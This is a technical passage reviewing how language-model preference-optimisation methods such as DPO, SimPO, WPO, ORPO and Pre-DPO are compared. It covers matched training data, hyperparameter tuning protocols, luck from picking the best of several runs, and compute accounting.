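The responses themselves can matter even more than their labels. *WPO* (2024) introduces weighted preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that gives a pair more weight when the model in training would itself be likely to write the two responses. The experiments also compare two versions of the training data. One is UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. The other is a hybrid dataset, built in four steps:

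1. Sample five responses per UltraFeedback prompt from the starting model.
2. Add a sixth response written by GPT-4 Turbo.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo score all six.
4. Choose a response with a score of 5 or 6, pair it with a random response that scored at least a point lower, and drop the prompt if no such pair exists.

Each score is an average over five training runs with different random seeds:

| Starting model | Pairs | LC win rate, DPO (%) | LC win rate, WPO (%) |
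|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Mistral Base | Hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | UltraFeedback | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Hybrid | 44.2 | 45.8 |

Changing the preference pairs raised DPO's score by 17.3 and 16.0 points, while changing the loss on the same pairs added between 1.6 and 5.6 points. The standard deviations across seeds are all below 2 points, so chance can't explain the gains from changing the pairs.

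The hybrid data changes the responses, the labeller, the rule for selecting pairs and the number of prompts at once, so we can't tell from these experiments how much each contributes. GPT-4 Turbo is also AlpacaEval 2's judge, so the benchmark may exaggerate the improvement. On MT-Bench, where an older GPT-4 gives answers to 80 questions a score out of ten, DPO's average on Mistral fell from 7.36 to 7.14 with the hybrid data. MT-Bench separates methods poorly and these scores vary a lot between seeds, so the drop means little, but there is no sign of a large gain.

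Combining the two papers gives four datasets for the same starting model, method and prompts:

| Responses | Labels | LC win rate of Llama 3 Instruct after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's, from other models | GPT-4 | 28.2 |
| The starting model's own | PairRM | 40.3 |
| The starting model's own, plus one from GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 44.2 |
| The starting model's own | ArmoRM | 48.2 |

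Both papers report 26.0% for the starting model, so UltraFeedback's own pairs improved it by only 2.2 points. The training settings differ between the papers, which could account for a few points of difference between rows. Even so, the best result used no responses from a stronger model. Choosing well among the model's own responses can apparently improve the pairs as much as adding a stronger model's responses.

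Training on a model's own responses doesn't always improve results. When *WPO* trained both starting models only on their own responses, Llama 3 Instruct did better than it had on UltraFeedback, but Mistral Base did slightly worse. The paper attributes this to the lower quality of Mistral's responses, since a model trained on weak chosen responses learns to imitate them. Both models did best on the hybrid data.

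Teacher responses can easily distort a comparison between papers. WPO reached an LC win rate of 76.7%, compared with 72.4% for SimPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Both runs started from Gemma-2-9B-it and used UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM's labels. But only the WPO run included a GPT-4 Turbo response for each prompt, and this alone could account for the 4.3-point difference. Training SimPO or DPO on the same six responses per prompt would have shown whether it did.

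### Online and offline training on the same data

DPO and SimPO usually train offline, on a fixed set of pairs. Online methods sample new responses from the current model throughout training. Offline and online training usually differ in which responses they use, how many they use and where the labels come from, so it is hard to tell from a simple comparison why one is better.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed a closer comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgement and used it to label a fixed set of pairs. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter language model directly on these pairs. The online runs used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled new responses as the language model produced them. Both used IPO's loss,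 and the labelled pairs were their only information about the large model's preferences.

Tang and colleagues compared the runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The online runs generally performed better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks. The offline runs had the advantage in tuning, because the researchers searched over learning rates, regularisation and training length for them but used one configuration for the online runs.

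To test whether online runs did better because they trained on better data, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000 in total (4,000 steps of 32 pairs). An offline run on these pairs in their original order makes the same updates and ends with the same model, apart from small numerical differences. Training on the shuffled pairs generally gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, although on one task, built from Chatbot Arena conversations, it came close to the online result.

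Two runs with the same starting model, loss, responses and labels can still differ because of the order of the pairs. In the original order, each pair comes from roughly the model about to be trained on it. After shuffling, a pair from the end of training may appear at the beginning, when the model would be unlikely to generate either response. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses need to be close to the current model's but need not be exactly on-policy.

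High-quality data did not make up for a lack of this closeness. Tang and colleagues trained the starting model offline on pairs generated by the final online model, which was much better, but the starting model barely improved. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. The hybrid data in *WPO* meets this condition because each prompt has only one GPT-4 Turbo response, so every pair contains at least one response from the starting model. That may be why responses from a much stronger model helped there.

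These results come from small T5 models, and the effect of order may be weaker in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in the standard setups. When Tang and colleagues used models with up to 11 billion parameters, the performance gap between training on shuffled data and training online narrowed considerably on two of three tasks. With a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the chosen response, training on shuffled data largely matched online training even in small models.

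The order of training pairs matters less to a fair comparison when DPO and SimPO use fixed pairs, because both methods normally see them in random order. Order matters when one method generates new pairs between rounds, as DICE does. Giving the baseline the final collection of pairs would match the content of the data but not when each pair entered training.

### An outside model as the reference

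Researchers can also use a stronger model as DPO's reference without changing the preference pairs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* tested this for the Mistral and Tulu 2 models with two outside references, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Pan and colleagues cite the work as background to their own method and as evidence that a stronger and more suitable reference helps in certain cases.

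The outside model need not be related to the model being trained. It can even use a different tokenizer, because any reference contributes only one number per pair, calculated from complete responses.

Those numbers still carry outside information, because they act as the large model's graded rating of each pair, which DPO uses to set that pair's weight. A run with such a reference uses the same prompts, responses and labels as a run with an ordinary one, but the two don't have equal resources. A fair test of Pre-DPO against a run with a stronger outside reference would therefore have to count the stronger model as an advantage for that run.

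### Data, algorithm and reward model compared

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared these factors in one project, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and averaged results over 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training.

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train on 14 versions of the preference data and got average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. UltraFeedback gave the highest average and Chatbot Arena conversations the lowest. Training on the Chatbot Arena data reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The researchers then compared DPO on five datasets with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. They trained each reward model on the same pairs that DPO used, and PPO scored an average of 0.7 points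 higher.

Comparing the 9.5-point difference for data with the 0.7-point difference for the algorithm exaggerates the contrast, because the first is the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets and the second is the gap between two good algorithms. The median dataset scored 57.2, so choosing UltraFeedback over a typical alternative raised the score by 3.8 points. Data still matters more than the algorithm on this measure, which agrees with Ivison and colleagues, who rank data first, the algorithm second, the reward model third and the prompts used in reinforcement learning fourth.

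However, the ranking depends on the benchmark. PPO led DPO by 3.4 points on average on AlpacaEval 2, so an average over many abilities can hide a difference that is clear on a chat benchmark. The choice of dataset made little difference to factual knowledge, where every result was within a point of the starting model.

A small change in labelling raised the average score by 0.7 points, which equals PPO's average lead over DPO. UltraFeedback provides an overall score for each response as well as separate scores for each quality. Ranking responses by the overall score gave an average of 60.3, and ranking them by the mean of the separate scores gave 61.0. Results from two papers that both used UltraFeedback could therefore differ by this much even if their methods were the same.

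Improving the reward model for PPO had little effect on the language model's overall average. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters, with the same UltraFeedback training data, raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, although accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a larger mixture of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a direct test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model's average fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. A reward model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will confound a comparison.

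### What matched data must fix

Replacing UltraFeedback's pairs, changing the labeller or changing the starting model can each move the length-controlled (LC) win rate by more than most new losses do. Pre-DPO's average gain, for instance, is 2.5 points. A difference in any of these factors can create or hide a lead of that size, so using UltraFeedback for both methods is far from enough to make a comparison fair.

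For an offline comparison, matched data means that both methods receive:

- **The same prompts.** The number matters as well as the source.
- **The same responses.** Researchers should generate them once and give every method the same texts.
- **The same labels.** This includes the rule that turns scores into pairs, such as taking the best and worst of five.
- **The same filtering.** If one method drops difficult or ambiguous pairs, the baseline needs a run on the reduced set.
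- **The same chat template.** This is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's.

The selection rule in *WPO* filtered some prompts out of the hybrid data. Restoring them with their original UltraFeedback pairs raised WPO's LC win rate from 45.8% to 48.6% on Llama 3 Instruct and from 42.0% to 43.1% on Mistral Base. The 2.8-point gain on Llama 3 Instruct is larger than WPO's 1.6-point lead over DPO on the hybrid data.

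Chat templates can affect results in less obvious ways. Some versions of the Llama 3 tokenizer, when used with a common text-generation program, occasionally add the start-of-text marker twice, which can change benchmark scores. Meng and colleagues also give a template mismatch as one possible reason their models got worse at mathematics. The template therefore has to be the same for every method, and in both training and testing.

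Following a published procedure does not reproduce the data exactly. *RainbowPO* adopts Meng and colleagues' procedure for Llama 3 Instruct, with five responses per prompt and ArmoRM's labels, but sampling is random, so a new set of responses will differ from the original. Researchers need to either retrain the baselines on their own pairs or train their method on pairs that the baseline's developers have released.

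## Comparisons of many methods under one tuning protocol

Two methods can share a starting model, prompts, responses and labels and still compete on unequal terms, because researchers choose a learning rate and a β for each. In one of SimPO's experimental setups, doubling the learning rate alone raised the LC win rate by 9.1 points. A fair comparison also needs a shared tuning protocol, which fixes how widely researchers search each method's hyperparameters, how many runs they make and which score they use to pick the best run.

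### Why tuning belongs to the method

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) counts the tuning protocol as part of a training algorithm, along with the update rule and learning rate schedule. The same reasoning applies to preference optimisation. A loss with a free β defines a family of methods, and an experiment can test only some of them. Any reported score therefore depends on both the loss and the search that found its settings. In this sense, DPO with β searched down to 0.01 and DPO with β searched down to 0.001 are different methods.

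Optimizers are an older example. Dahl and colleagues cite a 2021 survey that lists well over a hundred of them. Each came with a paper claiming significant benefits, yet most practitioners never use any of them. Dahl and colleagues blame this partly on a conflict of interest, since the main evidence for a technique is usually the paper that introduces it, and the technique's inventors also control the baselines.

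They then built search spaces for eight popular optimizers and ran tens of thousands of tuning trials on tasks such as translation and speech recognition. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW scored higher than simpler ones such as heavy ball, in large part because the researchers found it harder to construct good search spaces for the simpler ones. Ease of tuning is a real advantage to someone with a small budget, and their benchmark requires every entrant to account for the tuning it needs.

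### The best of several runs

The two-stage search by Pan and colleagues amounts to 15 runs for DPO (seven values of β, then eight runs at other learning rates) and 20 for SimPO (12 combinations of β and γ, then eight more runs). If they tuned Pre-DPO the same way as DPO, that took another 15 runs after they had tuned the guide. A Pre-DPO score would then follow 30 runs with a DPO guide or 35 with a SimPO guide, compared with 15 for DPO alone.

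More runs raise the best score even if the settings make no difference at all. Suppose every run has the same true quality μ, and random error with a standard deviation of *s* is added to its score. The best of *n* runs is then expected to score

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n\, s$$

where, for normally distributed errors, $c_n$ takes these values:

| Number of runs, *n* | 1 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 30 | 48 |
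|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_n$ | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

With a standard deviation of one point, for example, a new method identical to its baseline would appear 1.7 points better if its inventors tried 15 settings for it and ran the baseline once. That difference is two-thirds of Pre-DPO's average gain in LC win rate.

This doesn't explain Pre-DPO's gain, though, because its final score and DPO's are both the best of about 15 runs, so the luck should roughly cancel. By this calculation, giving DPO all 30 runs would add only another 0.3 points. A small complication is that the second round could gain something if luck in training made the guide a better model, rather than only raising its test score.

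The formula also tends to overstate the effect, because runs with neighbouring settings have correlated scores, and if one setting is far better than the others, chance has little influence on which setting scores highest.

How much of this luck remains in the published score depends on which score researchers used to pick the winning setting. If they select on AlpacaEval 2 and then report the same AlpacaEval 2 result, all of it remains. Selecting on different prompts removes the luck in the test answers, and retraining the chosen setting with a new random seed removes the luck in training. Like Pan and colleagues, Meng and colleagues don't specify which score they used to choose their settings.

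### SimPO's comparison of nine methods

Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers may have underestimated tuning and so reported weak baselines. They searched four learning rates for every method, along with settings specific to each loss. The table below gives the number of combinations in those ranges (they may not have run every one) and the LC win rates:

| Method | Combinations | Mistral Base (%) | Mistral Instruct (%) | Llama 3 Base (%) | Llama 3 Instruct (%) |
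|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 16 | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 64 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| DPO | 12 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 16 | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| CPO | 12 | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| KTO | 12 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 16 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| R-DPO | 48 | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 48 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

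SimPO scores highest in every column. DPO, then a year old, beats six of the other seven methods in every column, and R-DPO beats it in at least one. Most of the published improvements on DPO therefore disappeared when a single group tuned and tested all the methods.

Luck from searching up to four times as many hyperparameter combinations can't explain much of SimPO's lead over DPO. If run scores had a standard deviation of one point, the best of 48 runs would beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 points, and SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4. R-DPO also had 48 combinations, yet it trails SimPO by 3.6 to 4.8 points. SLiC-HF had the largest search and ranked near the bottom.

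The range of values is a more serious concern than their number. Meng and colleagues tried no β below 0.01 for DPO, although their analysis of Mistral Base found that a smaller β can raise the LC win rate. However, they used DPO to pick the sampling temperature for Llama 3 Base from five values and then applied that temperature to every method, which probably favoured DPO.

### Eight losses under a wider search

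Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a broader comparison, published at ICML 2026. None of the original losses was theirs, so they had less reason than most to favour a winner. They chose eight:

- DPO, IPO and SimPO
- ORPO and ASFT, with changes described below
- NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, three variants that keep DPO's log-ratio to a reference model but use it differently

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each fine-tuned on UltraChat. Each fine-tuned model was then trained separately with all eight losses, on the same preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

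ORPO and ASFT didn't fit this plan as published, because both include a supervised term in their own loss and neither has a β. Gorbatovski's group kept only the preference terms and multiplied each response's score by a β. For ORPO this gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_w) - \beta\, r(y_l)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the response's length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Setting β to 1 recovers the original preference term.

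The new β changes how quickly a pair's gradient shrinks as the gap between its scores grows. Some software also uses the name β for a different parameter, the weight on ORPO's preference term. Without the supervised term, that weight only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, and the Adam optimizer used here largely cancels constant factors.

The plan was to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. Training one configuration took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, or one to two GPU-days. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days, which is more compute than all but a few groups could use for each new method.

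Even here the losses didn't get equal numbers of runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO got only seven, because the researchers fixed its learning rate and the ratio γ/β at values from the original SimPO work. They skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO after seeing scores fall at lower rates. NCA had the largest search:

| Loss | Runs in the 8B search | Llama 3.2 3B, LC (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, LC (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, LC, mean of top three settings (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard (%) |
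|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 18 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 7 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO with β | 24 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 36 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT with β | 24 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

On the 8B model, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are within 1.5 points of each other in LC win rate. NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT score at least 3.6 points below them.

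The settings appear to have been selected on AlpacaEval 2's LC win rate, so the LC scores partly reflect luck. The mean of each loss's three best settings gives an idea of how much. ORPO has the highest single score, but its mean is 2.6 points lower and ranks fourth. DPO's mean is only 0.7 points below its best score. The paper's description of ORPO as the best overall therefore rests partly on one very good run. The gap between the top four losses and the bottom four remains after averaging and also appears on Arena-Hard.

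### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how each loss uses the scores of the two responses. Pairwise losses, which include DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the two scores. Pointwise losses have a separate term for each response, so they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's regardless of that difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues put NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT in this second group.

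Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 2. With β = 1, a pairwise logistic loss is −log σ(3 − 2) = 0.31. If both scores fall by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the difference is still 1, so the loss is still 0.31. ASFT's pointwise loss is −log σ(3) − log σ(−2) = 2.18 before the shift and 0.95 after it. A model can therefore reduce the ASFT loss by lowering both scores, without changing the ranking.

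The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the grouping could be a coincidence. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The test compared the actual difference between the pairwise and pointwise averages with the difference under each of the other divisions. For the 8B model, the difference was 5.1 points in LC win rate and 4.9 on Arena-Hard, both with p = 0.014.

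The p-value of 0.014 is 1/70, the smallest this test can produce. It means the four pairwise losses took the top four places, and it would be the same however small their lead. The test also assumes that the researchers chose the grouping before seeing the scores. Several metrics give this p-value, but they aren't independent confirmations because they all measure the same trained models.

Better support comes from comparisons that change only the grouping. ORPO and ASFT use the same score for each response, and on the 8B model ORPO leads by 7.4 points. The researchers repeated this kind of comparison on mathematics problems with known answers, where no judge model was involved. They trained Qwen2.5 models at two sizes and added two more scores from the literature, each in a pairwise and a pointwise version. AlphaPO's score (unrelated to AlphaDPO's reference model) changes the shape of SimPO's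 reward, and the forward-KL score comes from a generalisation of DPO. The figures below are average accuracies on six tests:

| Score used by both versions | 7B: pairwise / pointwise (%) | 14B: pairwise / pointwise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO / ASFT) | 29.7 / 29.0 | 32.8 / 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 / 29.2 | 31.6 / 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 / 26.4 | 28.4 / 27.5 |

The pairwise version wins all six comparisons. At 7B, its leads for AlphaPO and forward KL are only 0.2 and 0.3 points, about the size of the standard deviations across four random seeds, so the evidence that pairwise losses consistently win at that size is weak. At 14B, the leads are clear, and all four standard pairwise losses also beat all four standard pointwise ones.

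The pattern isn't universal. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average LC difference was 0.5 points (p = 0.057). When the same model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, had the highest.

The range of learning rates may also have been too narrow. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate tried, 3 × 10⁻⁷, so lower rates might have narrowed the gap. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tried, so they might also have improved with higher ones.

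### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Both responses to one prompt may score high while both responses to another score low. A pointwise loss pushes these average levels towards a common value, while a pairwise loss is unaffected by them. In their account, this waste matters most at intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on an easy task and can't remove the differences between prompts on a very hard one anyway.

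A small simulation fits this account. The researchers trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers, repeating each configuration with 1,000 random seeds. All the losses were equally accurate when prompts did not differ in level. When they did, pairwise losses did better at an intermediate network size, but this advantage disappeared in larger networks. However, the researchers labelled the real tasks easy, intermediate or hard largely from the results they wanted to explain. An independent measure of difficulty would make the theory much easier to test.

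There is also a problem with β. The simulation fixed it at 1, where a pointwise loss pushes hard on the average level, but the best values in the real runs were far smaller. Cal-DPO did best at β = 0.0003 on the 8B model. Apart from a much weaker pairwise term, its loss is

$$\big(r_w - T\big)^2 + \big(r_l + T\big)^2, \qquad T = \frac{1}{2\beta} \approx 1667$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios to the reference model. At the first step both are zero, so the upward push on the chosen response exactly matches the downward push on the rejected one, just as in a pairwise loss. If both log-ratios later fall to −100, the pushes are 3,534 and 3,134. The imbalance, which is the part that shifts the average level, is only about 6% of the total. So unless log-ratios move by many hundreds, Cal-DPO spends little of its gradient on average levels.

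These numbers could also be explained by how Cal-DPO weights pairs. Its targets are so far away that it gives nearly the same weight to every pair throughout training, whereas DPO reduces the weight on pairs the model has already learned. A loss equal to −($r_w$ − $r_l$) could distinguish between the two explanations, because it does not depend on average levels but still gives every pair a constant weight. If it scored as badly as the pointwise losses, constant weights would be the more likely cause.

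### What changed SimPO's lead

The wider search nearly eliminated SimPO's advantage over DPO in LC win rate:

| Base model | SimPO's lead, 2024 comparison (points) | SimPO's lead, 2026 comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.4 | Between −1.5 and +0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) or Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Not tested | −0.9 |

On Mistral, DPO's score rose more than SimPO's between 2024 and 2026. DPO went from 15.1% to at least 22.5%, while SimPO went from 21.5% to 23.1%. DPO's best β in the new search was 0.005 on Mistral and 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, both outside the range that Meng and colleagues tried.

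The 2024 search range was even further off for IPO. In both papers' version of the loss, IPO trains each pair towards a log-ratio gap of 1/(2β). The smallest β in the 2024 search was 0.01, which sets a target gap of 50. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.001, which sets a target of 500, worked best on all three models. IPO trailed DPO in all four columns of the 2024 LC results, but in the 2026 comparison it beat DPO on Llama 3.1 8B and had the highest LC win rate of all eight losses on Mistral.

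The two projects also differed in other ways, including the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning (2 × 10⁻⁵ in 2024 and 6 × 10⁻⁶ in 2026) and, on Mistral, the sampling temperature (0.7 in 2024 and 0.9 in 2026), so DPO's improvement can't all be attributed to the search range. But DPO averaged 20.6% over five seeds in the *WPO* experiments, which also trained Mistral Base on UltraFeedback, so the 15.1% looks low.

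SimPO got only seven runs on the 8B model, so it may have been tuned too little. Those runs did include the settings that Meng and colleagues had found best for Llama 3 Base (β = 2.0, γ = 1.0 and a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷), and β = 1.0 did better. Too little tuning is a stronger concern on Mistral, where the listed values of γ stop at 1.0 and the 2024 optimum was 1.6. SimPO still led DPO on Arena-Hard by 2.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, though the 95% intervals overlap.

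On the mathematics problems, DPO scored about 1.3 points higher than SimPO at both model sizes. SimPO's best β was 20 in both cases, the largest value tried, so a larger β might have raised its scores.

### Whether ORPO with a β is still ORPO

ORPO trailed DPO by 6.0 points on Llama 3 Base in 2024, and led it by 1.4 on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. Its defenders might welcome this result, but critics could say that it belongs to a different method. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the changes separately on Llama 3.1 8B. For these runs they used only UltraFeedback, taking its chosen responses for supervised fine-tuning, and kept β at 1:

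| Method | LC win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO from the base model, supervised term kept | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO from the fine-tuned model, supervised term kept | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO from the fine-tuned model, supervised term removed | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO from the fine-tuned model | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Removing the supervised term after fine-tuning raises ORPO's LC win rate by 10.7 points and brings it level with DPO. In 2024, Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the fine-tuned model and kept the term for fairness, and they reported that this worked better than starting from the base model. In the newer experiments, that combination performs worst of the three ORPO versions.

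The supervised term might have done less harm with a different weighting. In the one-stage runs, the best weight on the preference term was 1.0, the largest value tried. A larger weight would have reduced the supervised term's share of the loss and might have improved the one-stage results further.

Adding β matters less for ORPO than removing the supervised term. In the main UltraChat experiments, tuning β raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points on the 8B model. Without that gain, ORPO would have scored about 24.8%, or 2.0 points below DPO. ASFT gained 8.3 points from its β but still scored lowest.

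So the objection is correct about ORPO as published. Its main attraction was that it needed no separate fine-tuning stage, but the modified version does need one. The original version scores 8.6 points below DPO in these experiments, and the later results give no reason to rate it higher.

The objection is weaker against the researchers' conclusion, which is about the components of a loss. They want to know whether a log-odds score is worse than a log-ratio to a reference model. If they had tuned β for DPO but fixed it at 1 for ORPO, they could not have separated the effect of the score from the effect of tuning. With β tuned for both, the log-odds score does about as well. This result is the relevant one for designing a new loss, while the original recipe's result is more relevant for choosing between published methods.

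### What an independent comparison can settle

Dahl and colleagues warn that comparisons made after the fact rarely convince everyone, because a method's supporters can always find fault with the setup. In the 2026 comparison, they could object to SimPO's seven runs, the lowest learning rates for pointwise losses and the altered ORPO, among other things. None of these faults seems large enough to restore the gaps of several points between DPO and SimPO on the Base models.

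The results still depend on the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of UltraChat before preference optimisation. About 10% was enough for every loss function to reach at least 95% of its full-data score. At 3%, ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO but still trailed DPO and IPO. However, they reused the settings that had worked best with all of UltraChat, so some loss functions may have scored lower only because those settings no longer suited the weaker starting model.

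No independent replication of their study seems to have appeared. They discuss one other recent comparison, *Insights into Alignment* by Saeidi and colleagues (2025), and note that it covers fewer methods and uses only one model size and a fixed β. A fixed β favours whichever methods suit that value.

Pre-DPO wasn't among the eight methods, but the results on Llama 3.2 3B are relevant to its baselines because Pan and colleagues trained the same base model on the same two datasets. Their DPO baseline did best at β = 0.005, the smallest value they tried. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried 0.003 and 0.001 but found 0.01 best, with an LC win rate of 11.4%. Pre-DPO's gain on this model is therefore less likely to be due to an undertuned DPO baseline. That explanation remains possible for Qwen2.5-7B Base, because both of the larger models in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison did best at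 0.005 or below.

In the newer comparison, all eight losses scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on the 3B model, while Pre-DPO with a SimPO guide reached 18.1% in the Pre-DPO paper. Part of that difference must come from the setup, because the SimPO baseline scored 13.1% in the Pre-DPO paper and 10.6% in the newer comparison. Running Pre-DPO from the newer comparison's fine-tuned model, with the same preference pairs and hyperparameter search, would show how much of the rest comes from the method. Each run takes one to two GPU-days for an 8B model, and presumably less for a 3B one, so two searches of 15 runs each would use at most a tenth of the full comparison's compute.

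## Counting compute and distance from the starting model

Pan and colleagues say that two epochs of DPO use as much compute as Pre-DPO. Whether they are right depends on which computations one counts. Even when two methods use equal compute, one may perform better because it moved the model further from its starting point, which the baseline could also have done with other settings.

### What "matched compute" can mean

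The simplest rule is equal epochs, where both methods pass through the data the same number of times, but a pass can take more computation with one method than with the other. Equal training operations corrects for this by counting the arithmetic. Equal GPU-hours is closer to what a laboratory pays, but it also depends on the hardware and how efficient the code is. Equal total cost is the broadest rule because it includes sampling responses, labelling them and every tuning run left out of the results table.

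Two methods can use the same compute under one of these rules and very different amounts under another, so a claim of "matched compute" means little unless the paper says which rule it used.

### Operations per token

Pan and colleagues give no operation count, but a common approximation lets us estimate one. For a model with *N* parameters, a forward pass, which computes the probabilities, takes about 2*N* operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about 4*N*.

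SimPO runs one model forwards and backwards, so it costs 6*N* per token of training data. DPO also needs a forward pass through the reference model, which brings it to 8*N*. The rest is addition:

| Training | Operations per token | Relative to one epoch of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, one epoch | 6*N* | 0.75 |
| DPO, one epoch | 8*N* | 1 |
| SimPO, two epochs | 12*N* | 1.5 |
| DPO, two epochs, reference scores stored | 14*N* | 1.75 |
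| Pre-DPO with a SimPO guide | 14*N* | 1.75 |
| DPO, two epochs | 16*N* | 2 |
| Pre-DPO with a DPO guide | 16*N* | 2 |

So two epochs of DPO use the same compute as Pre-DPO with a DPO guide if the software runs the reference model again in the second epoch. Researchers can instead store the frozen reference's scores after one pass and save 2*N*. Storing scores doesn't reduce Pre-DPO's compute within a single run of each round, because each of its two references processes every pair only once.

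Pre-DPO with a SimPO guide uses 14*N* of compute, and two epochs of SimPO use 12*N*. An exact match would take two and a third epochs of SimPO, but the difference is small enough that a two-epoch run would still be a useful control.

Including the tuning runs changes the comparison again. If each run lasted one epoch, Pan and colleagues' 15 DPO runs used 15 × 8*N* = 120*N* per token, and their 20 SimPO runs used 20 × 6*N*, which is also 120*N*. SimPO's larger search cancels out the compute its loss saves in each run. Pre-DPO's second search of 15 runs brings its total to 240*N* with either guide. Storing scores saves more compute over a whole DPO search than in a single run, because all the runs share one reference. It would cut the 15 DPO runs from 120*N* to 92*N*.

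### SimPO's measured savings

By this count, SimPO should need 25% fewer operations than DPO. Meng and colleagues measured a run-time saving of roughly 20% when training Llama 3 Base on eight H100 GPUs. The count leaves out work that both methods share, such as updating the weights and moving data between GPUs. If that shared work took as long as one extra forward pass, the saving would be 2 in 10, or 20%.

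They also measured about 10% less memory per GPU, which is plausible. In a common mixed-precision setup, the model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, while the frozen reference model takes 2. Removing the reference model therefore saves at most about 11%, and less once intermediate results are included.

In a footnote, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could be as memory-efficient as SimPO if the software ran the reference model's forward passes separately, though they add that this isn't standard practice. Separating the passes saves memory even in a single epoch, but it saves operations only when a later epoch or another run reuses the scores. SimPO's memory saving therefore depends on how DPO is usually implemented, while its saving in operations for a single one-epoch run comes from a loss that doesn't use a reference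 model.

### Why equal epochs can still be unfair

A second epoch can also change the learning rate throughout training. Pan and colleagues used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly and then falls smoothly to almost zero. One epoch takes about 480 updates. If the schedule is stretched to cover two epochs, the learning rate is still about half its peak after 480 updates, and the sum of the learning rates over all updates doubles. A peak rate that suits one epoch can therefore be too high for two.

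Pre-DPO avoids this because its second round goes back to the starting model with a fresh schedule. Its final model has had 480 updates, compared with 960 for the two-epoch baseline. The two procedures use the same number of operations, but the baseline uses all of them to update one model.

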